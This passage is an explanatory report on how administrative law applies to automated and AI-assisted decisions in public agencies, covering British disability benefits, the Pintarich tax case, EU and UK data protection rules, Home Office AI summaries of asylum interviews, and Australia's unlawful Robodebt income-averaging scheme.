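# How AI systems in public agencies can meet administrative law duties

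## How agencies decide cases and what the law asks of them

Administrative law governs how public bodies use their powers and how people can challenge them. It applies when an agency refuses a disability benefit, assesses a tax or issues a visa, whether or not a computer program does part of the work. Agencies have used such programs for decades. The early ones followed written rules. Agencies later added statistical models that pick out risky cases and, in the last few years, language models, which read and write ordinary text. Courts test all of these tools mainly against duties that judges and legislators developed when human officials made every decision.

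AI is now common in government, though much of it is not closely involved in individual decisions. *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), a report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, found that 35 of the 36 member countries that answered its survey used AI in at least one area of government, and 27 used it in public services. The answers cover 2023 and 2024 and exclude Germany and the United States. American federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses for 2025, 69% more than the year before, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Some of that growth reflects changes in reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* explains that the space agency NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425 and attributed the jump to such changes. Nearly 60% of the uses for which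 agencies gave a stage of development were still pilots or earlier. But some agencies already use AI in benefits work, including the Social Security Administration, where 17 uses, about half of its total, support service delivery and benefits processing.

### One claim from start to finish

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps people in England and Wales with the extra costs of long-term disability or ill health. In the three months to April 2026, people registered 250,000 new claims, according to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), and 4 million claimants were entitled to the benefit.

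A claimant registers, then fills in a form about how the condition affects daily life. If the claimant does not return the form by the deadline, the department automatically disallows the claim. Otherwise, fact-finding begins. In most cases, a health professional working for an assessment provider examines the claimant's situation and reports to the department, where a caseworker decides the claim.

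The caseworker now has to apply the rule. The PIP regulations list everyday activities, such as preparing food or moving around, and attach points to descriptions of how well a person can do them. A claimant with eight points gets the standard rate, and one with twelve gets the enhanced rate. The caseworker uses a medical report and the claimant's own account to decide which descriptions fit, then adds up the points. The first step takes judgement, and two careful caseworkers can disagree about it.

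Agencies also have discretion, which is the power to choose among lawful outcomes in light of the individual case. In PIP, the clearest example is the length of an award, which the department sets by considering the person's needs, any planned treatment and the likelihood of change. Until April 2026, awards with a review date could run from nine months to ten years. Since then, most new awards to people aged 25 or over have been set at four years, with a review after three. This change, which did not require a computer, has in effect replaced much of the individual choice with a default.

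Once the agency has decided, the claimant should get the decision in writing with reasons and a contact, as Disability Rights UK's *Appeals and mandatory reconsiderations* advises. Someone who disagrees must normally first ask for an internal review, which DWP calls mandatory reconsideration. A different decision-maker then looks at the case, according to Turn2us' *Challenging Department for Work and Pensions benefit decisions*. The government's guide, *Challenge a benefit decision (mandatory reconsideration)*, lists missed evidence and disagreement with the reasons among the grounds for asking. After the review, the claimant gets a letter that sets out the reasons and the evidence behind them, and usually has a month from the date of that letter to appeal to a tribunal independent of government.

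Over the five years to April 2026, 28% of completed reconsiderations changed the award. Roughly a third of the people who had an initial decision reconsidered then appealed, and DWP conceded 19% of those appeals before the hearing. Tribunals overturned 3% of all initial decisions that followed an assessment. This is not an error rate, because the total includes decisions that nobody challenged.

The tribunal can replace the department's decision with its own. Judicial review, the other route into court, is narrower because the judge checks whether the decision was lawful and usually does not decide the case afresh.

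### Three kinds of system and where they enter

A rules engine is a program that applies hand-written rules to the facts of a case. In his published lecture *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance* (Sales, 2025), Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, gives the example of a grant for pensioners' electricity bills that runs on "if A, then B" logic. An agency can use such a program to apply a rule and, if the rule leaves nothing to judgement, to produce the final outcome too. Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes, relies on a rules engine to calculate millions of monthly awards. The same inputs always give the same result, and a programmer can trace how the program reached it.

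Developers fit a statistical scoring model to past cases, and it then gives each new case a number, such as a risk of error or fraud. Agencies usually use the number in fact-finding, to help select the cases that officials will examine. DWP has a model for people who ask for an advance on their Universal Credit. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that the department's top official told MPs the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by flagging about 7,000 high-risk requests that a DWP agent then rejected. A score can also act more like a recommendation. The Home Office once used a tool that put risk ratings on visa applications, and those ratings significantly affected the outcomes, according to a second lecture, Sales (2025), in *AI and Public Law*.

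A language model is an AI model that produces text. It can summarise files, recommend outcomes or draft reasons, so caseworkers can use it both to review medical evidence near the start of a claim and to write the decision letter near the end. In the OECD survey, 20 of 36 countries used generative AI to support public servants with tasks such as drafting and search, and 15 used it for reports or summaries that inform decisions. Even a summary can affect a decision, because a caseworker who reads nothing else will not consider the facts it omits.

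British practice is cautious so far. The minister Andrew Western told Parliament that the Department for Work and Pensions automates some decisions and tells claimants when it has done so (Western (2025), in *Social Security Benefits*). Four months later, he said the department does not use generative AI to help people directly in making claims (Western (2026), in *Social Security Benefits*). This does not rule out use by staff, which the department is pursuing.

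A system's legal significance depends on its role in the particular case, which can be hard to determine. US federal policy reserves its stricter controls for "high-impact" uses, where the output is the principal basis for a decision or action. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that this test makes little technical sense because such systems usually inform a human who then acts. It is much easier to determine whether the AI was part of the process at all.

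### The duties

Lawyers sort the requirements of administrative law in different ways. Paul Miller, the Ombudsman of New South Wales, groups the Australian requirements under four headings: authorisation, procedure, assessment and documentation (Miller, in *A New ‘Machinery of Government’?*). English lawyers tend to start from the grounds on which a court will quash a decision. For someone claiming a benefit, the requirements can be reduced to six.

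- The agency must have legal authority for the decision, and the person to whom the legislation gives the power, or someone lawfully acting for that person, must exercise it.
- The procedure must be fair. The decision-maker has no stake in the outcome and gives the claimant a chance to put their case.
- The decision-maker must weigh the considerations that the law makes relevant and leave out those it makes irrelevant.
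- Where the law requires reasons, the agency must state the facts, rules and reasoning that justify the decision to the person affected.
- The agency should be consistent, treating cases alike where they are alike in the respects the law makes relevant. It must not apply a policy so rigidly that nobody considers the individual case, an error that lawyers call fettering.
- The claimant must have a route of challenge that can correct a wrong decision.

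These duties depend on each other. Without reasons, a claimant can hardly tell whether the caseworker considered the hospital letter, and a right of appeal is less useful if the claimant has to guess what to argue. Every agency that writes guidance for its caseworkers faces a tension between consistency and the ban on fettering.

Legal systems derive these duties from different sources and enforce them to different degrees. In the UK and much of the Commonwealth, judges developed most of them case by case through judicial review, and statutes have added to them. An English court asks whether the procedure was flawed, whether the decision-maker stayed within their powers and whether a reasonable decision-maker could have reached the outcome. English common law imposes no general duty to give reasons, as Sales points out, although many statutes impose one and fairness sometimes does. In *Doody*,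 a 1993 case about how long prisoners must serve, the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to show "how his mind is working". Australia's federal judicial review statute of 1977, by contrast, lets many people affected by a decision demand written reasons. English law protects consistency even less than reasons, because the Supreme Court has called equal treatment generally desirable but has not made it a free-standing principle.

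In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 covers federal agencies. Courts must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", and they judge it on the record, meaning the documents and data the agency considered. An agency that denies a written application must generally give at least a brief statement of its grounds. The Constitution also requires federal and state agencies to follow due process, or fair procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials cut off welfare payments. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. It held that the procedure required depends on the claimant's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, weighed against the burden on the government.

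Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives people a right to good administration, which includes the right to be heard, access to one's own file and the administration's duty to give reasons. The article applies to the EU's own institutions. National agencies are bound by similar general principles when they apply EU law, and otherwise by their own countries' procedural codes.

In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli, an Italian professor of administrative law, shows how a very simple program can conflict with several of these duties at once. The hypothetical case is based on real events in the Netherlands. A restaurant owner applies online for pandemic aid, and the website displays a notice that she does not qualify. She cannot correct the form or resubmit it. Nobody hears her and the notice contains no reasons, so a clerical slip may have lost her the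 money without her ever learning of it. Lawyers from several countries considered whether the notice was a "decision" at all. Many accepted that it could be, and Conticelli thinks such a refusal would probably be open to review.

### Rules made for officials, and what automation changes

A web page raises this puzzle for historical reasons. Sales recounts that English public law developed without a concept of the state as a single legal actor. Courts controlled individual officials, using orders first designed to keep lower courts within their jurisdiction, and expected an official to come and explain what he had done. The habit of looking for a responsible person persists. Parliament gives a statutory power to a legal person, and Miller concludes that a machine cannot hold such a power. The Supreme Court has also linked the right to be heard to the dignity of people who see themselves as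 responsible agents and expect a part in decisions about them.

The duties also assume that an official is there and has time to think about the case, and staffing may undermine that assumption before any court does. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts.

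There is still a serious case for automation. Claimants want quick answers, and agencies want to spend less on each one. Uniform decisions have legal as well as administrative value, and a program can apply one rule to every file, while no caseworker in a large welfare or immigration system can check a decision against all the earlier ones. Programmers can also make a system log each step, which could help an agency give reasons and help a reviewer test them. Human decisions are also a modest standard to beat if more than a quarter of PIP reconsiderations end in a different award.

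Sales pairs each benefit of AI with a risk. Fast, uniform decisions may also be rigid. A system may find patterns that officials would miss, but they may be unable to explain how it works. An audit trail helps only if somebody can read it, which commercial secrecy, a lack of technical skill or the complexity of the model may prevent. According to Brookings, administrators can trace an odd result from a database query step by step, but may be unable to explain or reproduce an AI system's suggestion to deny someone a benefit.

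Opacity is mainly a problem with scoring models and language models, while rules engines offer the best prospect of a readable trail. Yet two of the best-known failures involved simple arithmetic. The Universal Credit program counted whatever wages arrived within each monthly period. When a normal payday fell on a weekend or bank holiday and the employer paid on another day, two months' wages could be counted in one period, which sharply reduced the benefit. The Department for Work and Pensions argued that automated calculation for millions of people needed simple inputs, but in *Johnson* (2020) the Court of Appeal held the arrangement irrational. Australia's Robodebt programme, which recovered supposed overpayments, wrongly assumed that people had earned their income evenly across reporting periods. The government later refunded A$740 million to more than 381,000 people.

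When a caseworker misreads a rule, the mistake harms the people in one caseload, and a colleague may notice it. An error in code affects everyone whose facts trigger it, often without any of them seeing that something is wrong, and an outside vendor may have to rewrite the code to fix it. Miller expects mistakes in translating law into code to remain the most common source of unlawful conduct in automated government, ahead of problems specific to advanced AI.

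## Whether an official or a machine has made the decision

Parliament gave the power to award PIP to the Secretary of State for Work and Pensions, but civil servants decide the claims and the minister never sees them. English law has long accepted this. In *Carltona* (1943), a company objected that a civil servant had requisitioned its factory under a wartime power that belonged to the Commissioners of Works. The Court of Appeal upheld the requisition. It reasoned that ministers have too many functions to perform in person, so officials must perform most of them, and an official's decision counts in law as the minister's own, for which the minister answers to Parliament.

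The principle has limits even for human officials. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that a 1973 order detaining the Irish republican politician Gerry Adams was invalid because a junior minister had made it, and the legislation required the Secretary of State to consider it personally.

Sales warns that nobody can assume the *Carltona* principle extends to software. An agency also cannot assume that a statutory power to delegate to another person covers "delegation" to a program, since legislators will often not have considered automation. Part of the reasoning in *Carltona* does apply to software, because a department with millions of cases needs help deciding them. The reasoning about accountability is harder to apply. A minister can discipline an official, and a court can ask what that official considered. A program has no duties of its own, so a person must answer for its results, and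 if no official looked at the case, there may be nobody who can.

Caseworkers can still use programs as tools. If a caseworker chooses the PIP descriptions that fit the claimant and a rules engine adds up the points, the caseworker has made all the judgements the law requires. Sales sees little difficulty where AI helps an active human decision-maker. Doubt arises when nobody takes part in the individual case, even if someone supervises the whole system. The agency then needs a legal power to make decisions without a person in each case.

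### Fettering and the unusual case

A caseworker with full authority can still act unlawfully by accepting whatever the program recommends. In *British Oxygen* (1970), the leading English case on fettering discretion, the company applied for investment grants after spending more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each. The ministry had discretion to pay, but its policy was to refuse grants for items that cost less than £25. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. Lord Reid explained that a department with many applications may adopt a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, if the department is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say".

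This leaves an agency considerable room to write its policy into a program and apply it to ordinary cases. Problems arise when an applicant raises something new that the online form has no field for, or when a scoring model has no variable for a fact that matters. Sales argues that a human decision-maker must remain willing to consider such facts. He also doubts that AI is currently suited to evaluative questions, such as whether someone is "of good character", and suggests that the fettering rule may confine AI to an assisting role where the law confers discretion. A system might, for example, flag cases for an official to examine more closely.

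Courts have already dealt with this problem between human officials. In *Lavender* (1970), the housing minister refused permission to dig gravel from good farmland under a policy of refusing whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. An agency that tells its caseworkers never to depart from a score would be in much the same position. In Sales's view, using a system could be lawful if the official can show meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the outcome, and has considered all the relevant data. Whether busy caseworkers actually correct a system's mistakes is an empirical question.

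American law has no direct counterpart to the fettering rule, a point Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, takes from Yee-Fui Ng's book *Combatting the Code*. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), for example, the Supreme Court allowed the Social Security Administration to use published tables that combined a disability claimant's age, education, work experience and physical capacity to determine whether suitable jobs existed. Officials still had to assess each claimant's abilities at a hearing, but they did not have to reconsider the state of the job market every time.

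US courts focus on the agency's explanation, which must connect the facts it found with the choice it made. A maxim from 1936 holds that "the one who decides must hear", but five years later, in the same litigation, the Supreme Court discouraged judges from probing an official's mental processes. A claimant who suspects that an official merely signed what a program produced may therefore struggle to prove it. Pasquale discusses a Nevada plan for a Google language model to recommend rulings in unemployment appeals, with a human referee reviewing each recommendation. The plan was meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. English or Australian lawyers would ask whether five minutes was long enough for the referee to exercise independent judgement. American lawyers would have to challenge the explanation or the fairness of the procedure instead.

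### The duty to consider the material

Some statutes require the decision-maker to consider particular material, and the strictest reading of that duty comes from the Federal Court of Australia's *Tickner v Chapman* (1995). The federal minister for Aboriginal affairs had imposed a 25-year ban on work on a bridge to Hindmarsh Island in South Australia to protect a significant Aboriginal area. The legislation required him to consider an expert's report and the public representations attached to it. He received these on a Friday, and the ban was dated the next day. Some of the material concerned matters that Aboriginal tradition required women to keep secret from men, and he relied on a summary.

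All three judges found the ban unlawful. Chief Justice Black held that the duty to consider the representations was personal. Justice Burchett accepted that staff could help the minister find out what the documents contained, but the minister then had to evaluate the contents and could not adopt someone else's assessment of their worth. A minister who reads only a summary is considering another person's view of the representations, and Justice Kiefel wrote, "A mere summary of them cannot suffice for this purpose".

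The ruling depends on the wording of one statute, and courts elsewhere have accepted summaries more readily. In *Peko-Wallsend* (1986), Australia's High Court allowed a minister to rely on a departmental summary, but the decision would be invalid if the summary left out an important fact that the minister was bound to consider. The English Court of Appeal took a similar approach in 2005. The decision-maker therefore bears the risk of omissions, which is difficult for a caseworker to manage if they cannot see what the summary leaves out.

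Courts can also infer a lack of consideration from how little time an official spent on a decision. In *Carrascalao* (2017), an Australian minister had at most 43 minutes to consider two visa cancellations with more than 700 pages of material, and the court concluded that this was not enough. Computer systems often record when an official opens and closes a file, so this kind of evidence may become easier for claimants to obtain. Canadian visa applicants have raised related complaints about Chinook, a tool that officers use to process applications in bulk.

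Pasquale argues that *Tickner* should apply to language models. He rejects the comparison between a model and a clerk who writes memos for a judge, because a clerk has some experience of the world the facts describe and a model only predicts the next piece of text. His second argument is stronger because it does not depend on what models can understand. Even a human-written summary was not enough in *Tickner*, so a better summariser would not by itself satisfy the duty. Pasquale does not expect ministers to read every page, but he thinks they must consider the core arguments themselves.

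### The tax letter in *Pintarich*

In these cases a person had meant to decide something, but the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned wording that a program had produced and no official had considered. Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014, his accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer in Hobart spoke to both men and then keyed details into a template for bulk letters. In the resulting letter, the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January and described the figure as including estimated interest. Pintarich paid that amount on the last day.

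The officer had not read the letter before it went out and could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. He had made no decision about the interest, because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. In 2016, the office agreed to waive only a very small part of it. Pintarich argued in court that the office had already used its power to waive the interest in the 2014 letter and could not use it again.

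All three judges agreed with him that, on a natural reading, the letter meant the office would accept the payment in full discharge of both tax and interest. Two of them still ruled against him. As AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) explains, they held that a decision normally involves both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter was an outward expression, but no official had reached the conclusion it expressed. The High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

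Justice Kerr dissented. He accepted that the two elements fairly describe how people generally make decisions, but not that every decision must have them. A person can decide something without explicit thought, and a judge's order can differ from what the judge intended, which is why courts have a rule for correcting slips. The two-part test also came from a case about a different question, whether a tribunal had finished deciding a refugee claim before a late submission arrived. Kerr pointed out that Australian departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk, and argued that the legal meaning of "decision" had to take account of this.

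The majority's view has awkward results for automated notices. An agency can refuse to honour a favourable letter that its program generated, even after the recipient has paid the sum requested. If no official reached the conclusion in an unfavourable notice, the notice may have no legal force, but the recipient may then be unable to use a review statute that covers only "decisions". Someone defending the agency could argue that the officials who designed and approved the program supplied the required mental process, but those officials thought about a rule or a template and knew nothing about the individual taxpayer.

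On Kerr's view, people can rely on or challenge what an agency sends them. The agency that chose to use a bad template bears the loss, which could be large if a fault generates thousands of mistaken waivers. Kerr's dissent offers a partial answer to this problem. In some circumstances, Australian law lets an agency treat a seriously flawed decision as no decision at all and make it again, though the tax office chose not to argue this. Kerr's approach would therefore not always bind an agency to its program's mistakes, but the agency would have to show a legal flaw, not just that nobody had read the letter.

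### What legislatures have done

A legislature can avoid much of this argument with a clause that treats a computer's output as an official's decision. Under Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the department may arrange for computer programs to make decisions, which count as the department head's own. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make the Secretary of State's decisions if an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. Claimants then have a decision they can appeal and an official to appeal against.

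These clauses attribute the decision to the Secretary of State, but they do not make it lawful. If the law confers discretion and the program applies a single fixed rule, the Secretary of State is responsible for a fettered decision. The program must also apply the right rule to the right facts.

Germany limits what an agency may automate. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, permits a fully automated administrative act only if another legal provision allows it and the agency has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". The latter term refers to evaluations that courts do not fully re-examine, so it does not cover every vague word in a statute. Under this test, an agency could automate the addition of PIP points but not an open choice about the length of an award. Tax and social security have their own rules. A German taxpayer can have an official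 look at a tax return that would otherwise be processed automatically by writing in a designated free-text field, which is a practical way to raise new information.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by EU or national law. Public agencies usually need to rely on authorisation by law, and the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards. For contracts and consent, the regulation itself requires that people can at least obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

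The word "solely" seemingly lets an agency avoid the rule by adding an official at the end of the process. The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, SCHUFA could deny making a decision, and the lender could say that its staff had made it but would lack the information needed to explain the score.

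Although *SCHUFA* concerned private lending, its reasoning also fits an agency that buys a score from a vendor or receives one from another department. Later that month, Austria's highest administrative court applied the same reasoning to a model that a public employment service had developed to sort jobseekers by their prospects. The court sent the case back for findings on how far the scores determined the outcome. The Court of Justice did not say how much reliance counts as strong, and *SCHUFA* was an easy case because a poor score almost always led the lender to refuse. Decisions by a caseworker who departs from the score in a third of cases would be much harder to classify.

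Britain has since moved away from the EU model. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in UK law with rules that generally permit significant automated decisions if safeguards are in place. The safeguards must give people information about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and ministers can make regulations about what that means. The Act keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, which affects benefits such as PIP, where most of the evidence concerns the claimant's health. British courts may take account of *SCHUFA* but are not bound by it. Complying with data protection law does not give an agency the legal power to make a decision if it lacks that power otherwise.

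### AI summaries of asylum interviews

The Home Office, which decides asylum claims in the UK, gives its caseworkers AI summaries of claimants' interviews, whose transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The summary tool uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o and reached all asylum caseworkers in April 2026, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants the department to suspend the tool. A second tool searches and summarises the department's information about conditions in claimants' home countries. A minister told Parliament that the summary tool is only an aid and that caseworkers cannot use it to decide a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026).

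That is a reasonable answer to the objection that officials have delegated the decision to the tool, and it keeps the tool outside the rules on solely automated decisions. The duty to consider the evidence is harder to satisfy if caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two eight-week pilots in 2024 of a tool that summarises transcripts. Caseworkers in two units took part, with 60 using the tool in the first pilot, 45 in the second and 15 in each comparison group. They logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Those with the summaries saved an average of 23 minutes, or 32%, when reviewing transcripts, which implies that the task normally took about 72 minutes. Quality checks on a sample of decisions found similar results in both groups.

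Specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The finding about decision quality therefore applies to summaries that had already passed an expert check. The caseworkers also reported their own times, and the units were not representative. Only 26 people answered the evaluation's survey, and about a quarter were not fully confident in the summaries. The summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from, which makes checking slower.

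After the rollout, specialists checked far fewer summaries. They sampled 203 between April and July 2026, and 22% failed the first assessment, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. Of 56 summaries that went to a second stage, 30 failed. The campaigners estimate that the sample was about 0.3% of the cases processed in that period. The 22% failure rate is not directly comparable with the pilot's 9%, because the tests may have differed. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reports that a summary now fails if specialists find it useless for orientation or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score whether it left out the most important facts, but a low score for this cannot by itself make the summary fail. Omissions are at least as serious as errors under the duty to consider the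 evidence.

Illingworth also argues that the 23 minutes saved are time caseworkers no longer spend reading the transcript, so the department cannot claim both the saving and a full reading. This is a fair suspicion, but the evaluation does not prove it because it did not measure how much of each transcript caseworkers read. Some used the summary as a refresher, and someone who already knows the outline of a case can read the transcript faster. Ministers have pointed to a monthly check on whether caseworkers considered all the evidence, which would be relevant here, though it does not cover the accuracy of the summaries.

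The main legal criticism so far is Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which three barristers wrote for the group. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* sets out their argument that caseworkers who rely on summaries run "a significant risk" of overlooking relevant evidence, and that an inaccurate summary could lead to a decision based on a material mistake of fact. The barristers also think that fairness entitles claimants to know about the tool and to see the summary, because claimants are well placed to correct it. The Home Office does not currently tell them. The department may also have breached its duty to make reasonable inquiries into the tool's accuracy before using it.

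This is advice to a campaigning client, and no court appears to have ruled on the tool. A claimant would have to show that the official missed something important, which is difficult without the summary. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use* describes a recent tribunal case that raised a different worry. The letter refusing a Moroccan woman's claim relied on a Home Office policy note from July 2021, which the judge found did not exist. Nothing published so far connects the error to the summary tool.

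The UK's independent borders inspector may examine the Home Office's AI asylum tools before a court rules on them. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's inspection topics. The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions, and it has promised to publish updated evaluations of the rollout.

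## Turning statutes into working code

An agency with clear legal power to automate a decision still needs someone to rewrite the statute as exact instructions for a rules engine. That person has to make legal choices even when the statute looks like simple arithmetic.

Many benefit laws contain an income test. A simple one might reduce the payment by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. Policy staff usually restate the test as "business rules" in plain language, and programmers write code from those, often without going back to the Act. The team has to settle at least four questions in the process.

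- **Definitions.** "Income" could mean what a person earned during the fortnight or what reached their bank account. The two differ for anyone paid in arrears. The Act may define the word in another section, and a programmer who picks the nearest field in the database has adopted one reading of it.
- **Gaps.** The Act may not say what happens if there is no payslip. A caseworker can phone the employer or leave the file open, but a program needs a defined next step, which then operates as a rule in every such case.
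- **Data.** The law may ask about a fortnight when the only records available in bulk are yearly totals. To get from one to the other, the team must make a factual assumption that is not in the Act.
- **Exceptions.** Statutes often state a general rule in one place and its exceptions in several others. The order in which a program checks them can change the result. Teams also tend to leave rare exceptions for staff to handle, and if the program never refers those cases to staff, the exception no longer exists in practice.

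A programmer can make any of these choices in an afternoon, without realising that it changes who gets paid.

### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, went wrong in the data it used and in how it handled missing information. According to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Department of Human Services obtained people's income figures from the tax office, spread them evenly over a period and compared the resulting fortnightly average with the income people had reported while on benefit. If the figures differed, the person had to explain why. If they did not supply enough information, the department determined that they owed a debt, which it could collect from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

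A simplified example shows the error. Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit with no income. Under the income test above, they were entitled to the full payment and owe nothing. Averaging gives a different answer:

- Income for the year: 13 × A$1,000 = A$13,000
- Average income: A$13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 a fortnight
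- Supposed overpayment: (A$500 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$200 a fortnight
- Claimed debt: 13 × A$200 = A$2,600

The entire debt comes from wages the person earned before claiming. The method would have been accurate for someone who earned A$500 every fortnight of the year. But Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor, found in government data that almost none of the recipients with income had fully stable earnings, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Students were especially exposed to this error because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, Whiteford explains in Austaxpolicy.

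The tax office and the benefits agency had compared their records for years before Robodebt. Officials used to investigate about 20,000 of the roughly 300,000 mismatches each year, whereas the automated scheme could send about 20,000 notices a week. The department achieved this largely by no longer having an official gather evidence of what each person had actually earned.

### Why the debts had no legal basis

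Deanna Amato, a former student, brought the case that ended the practice. In 2012, she received A$2,882.20 in Austudy, a student payment, over five fortnights. Six years later, the department demanded A$3,215.38, comprising an alleged debt of A$2,924.28 and a penalty. The alleged debt alone was more than she had received because the calculation included a fortnight in which she was not paid Austudy.

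Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) reports that the department sent eight letters to her old address. She learned of the debt only after the department had taken her tax refund of A$1,709.87. After she sued, the department used its legal powers to get records from her former employer and her bank, and concluded that it had overpaid her by A$1.48.

Amato's lawyer, Brumby-Rendell (2019), in *Written Submissions of the Applicant*, based the case on the wording of the Social Security Act 1991. Under the Act, a debt existed "if, and only if" one of its provisions created it, so Amato owed a debt only if she had received money to which she was not entitled. Entitlement depended on her income in each fortnight, and a yearly total does not show what she earned in any one of them. The Act let officials spread income over longer periods in listed situations, but hers was not one of them.

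The submissions also argued that the scheme reversed the burden of proof. The department needed a rational basis for finding a debt before it demanded money, but it started from an average that did not prove a debt and left people to show that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from many years earlier. If they did not reply, perhaps because the letter had gone to the wrong address, the debt stood.

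In November 2019, the government conceded that the averaging, the penalty and the seizure of the refund had all been unlawful. In orders agreed by both sides, the Federal Court stated that the conclusion that a debt existed was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", according to Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*. The case had no full hearing, so the court gave no reasoned judgment on the burden of proof.

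A class action led to a more precise statement of the law. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Justice Murphy (2021) declared a debt decision invalid if the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the department had relied only on averaged tax data to assume that the person earned more than they reported. The department needed other support for that assumption, such as evidence that the person was likely to have earned a constant wage. It could therefore still use averaging where other evidence showed steady earnings. A programmer could have coded this condition quite easily by making the system refer a case to an official whenever such evidence was missing.

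### What officials knew, and what it cost

The programmers may not have realised that averaging changed the law, but the departments had legal advice about it. Beach quotes the findings of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to obtain documents and question officials. In late 2014, lawyers in the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the Act. In February 2015, ministers received a briefing that the plan would need new legislation. But the proposal drafted for Cabinet by early March said no new legislation was needed. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

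The scheme continued even though many tribunal decisions rejected averaging. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$751 million of it. Some of the people it pursued died by suicide.

Murphy approved a first settlement of about A$112 million in June 2021, separate from the refunds. He saw little evidence then that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder was more likely. The Royal Commission later made thousands of documents public, and two members of the class action used them to seek a new hearing so they could add a claim of misfeasance in public office. That claim requires proof that officials knew they were exceeding their powers, or recklessly ignored that possibility, and that they knew of or ignored the risk of harm.

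The parties settled again before a court could decide that claim. On 23 June 2026, Beach set aside the 2021 orders with both sides' consent and approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. According to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026), A$475 million of this is compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants. SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above what it had hoped to save.

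Most eligible people can choose between a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750 and an individual assessment, which may include up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after a death that a Robodebt had contributed to. Beach expected the last payments by the end of July 2028. In September 2026, Parliament passed a bill to exempt the payments from tax and income tests (OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026)). The company that funded part of the litigation was awarded A$35 million and has appealed over its share (Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026)).

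### *Johnson*: a program that followed its regulations

Robodebt's calculation contradicted the statute. In *Johnson* (2020), the British case about wages and Universal Credit, the program followed the regulations, but the result was still unlawful.

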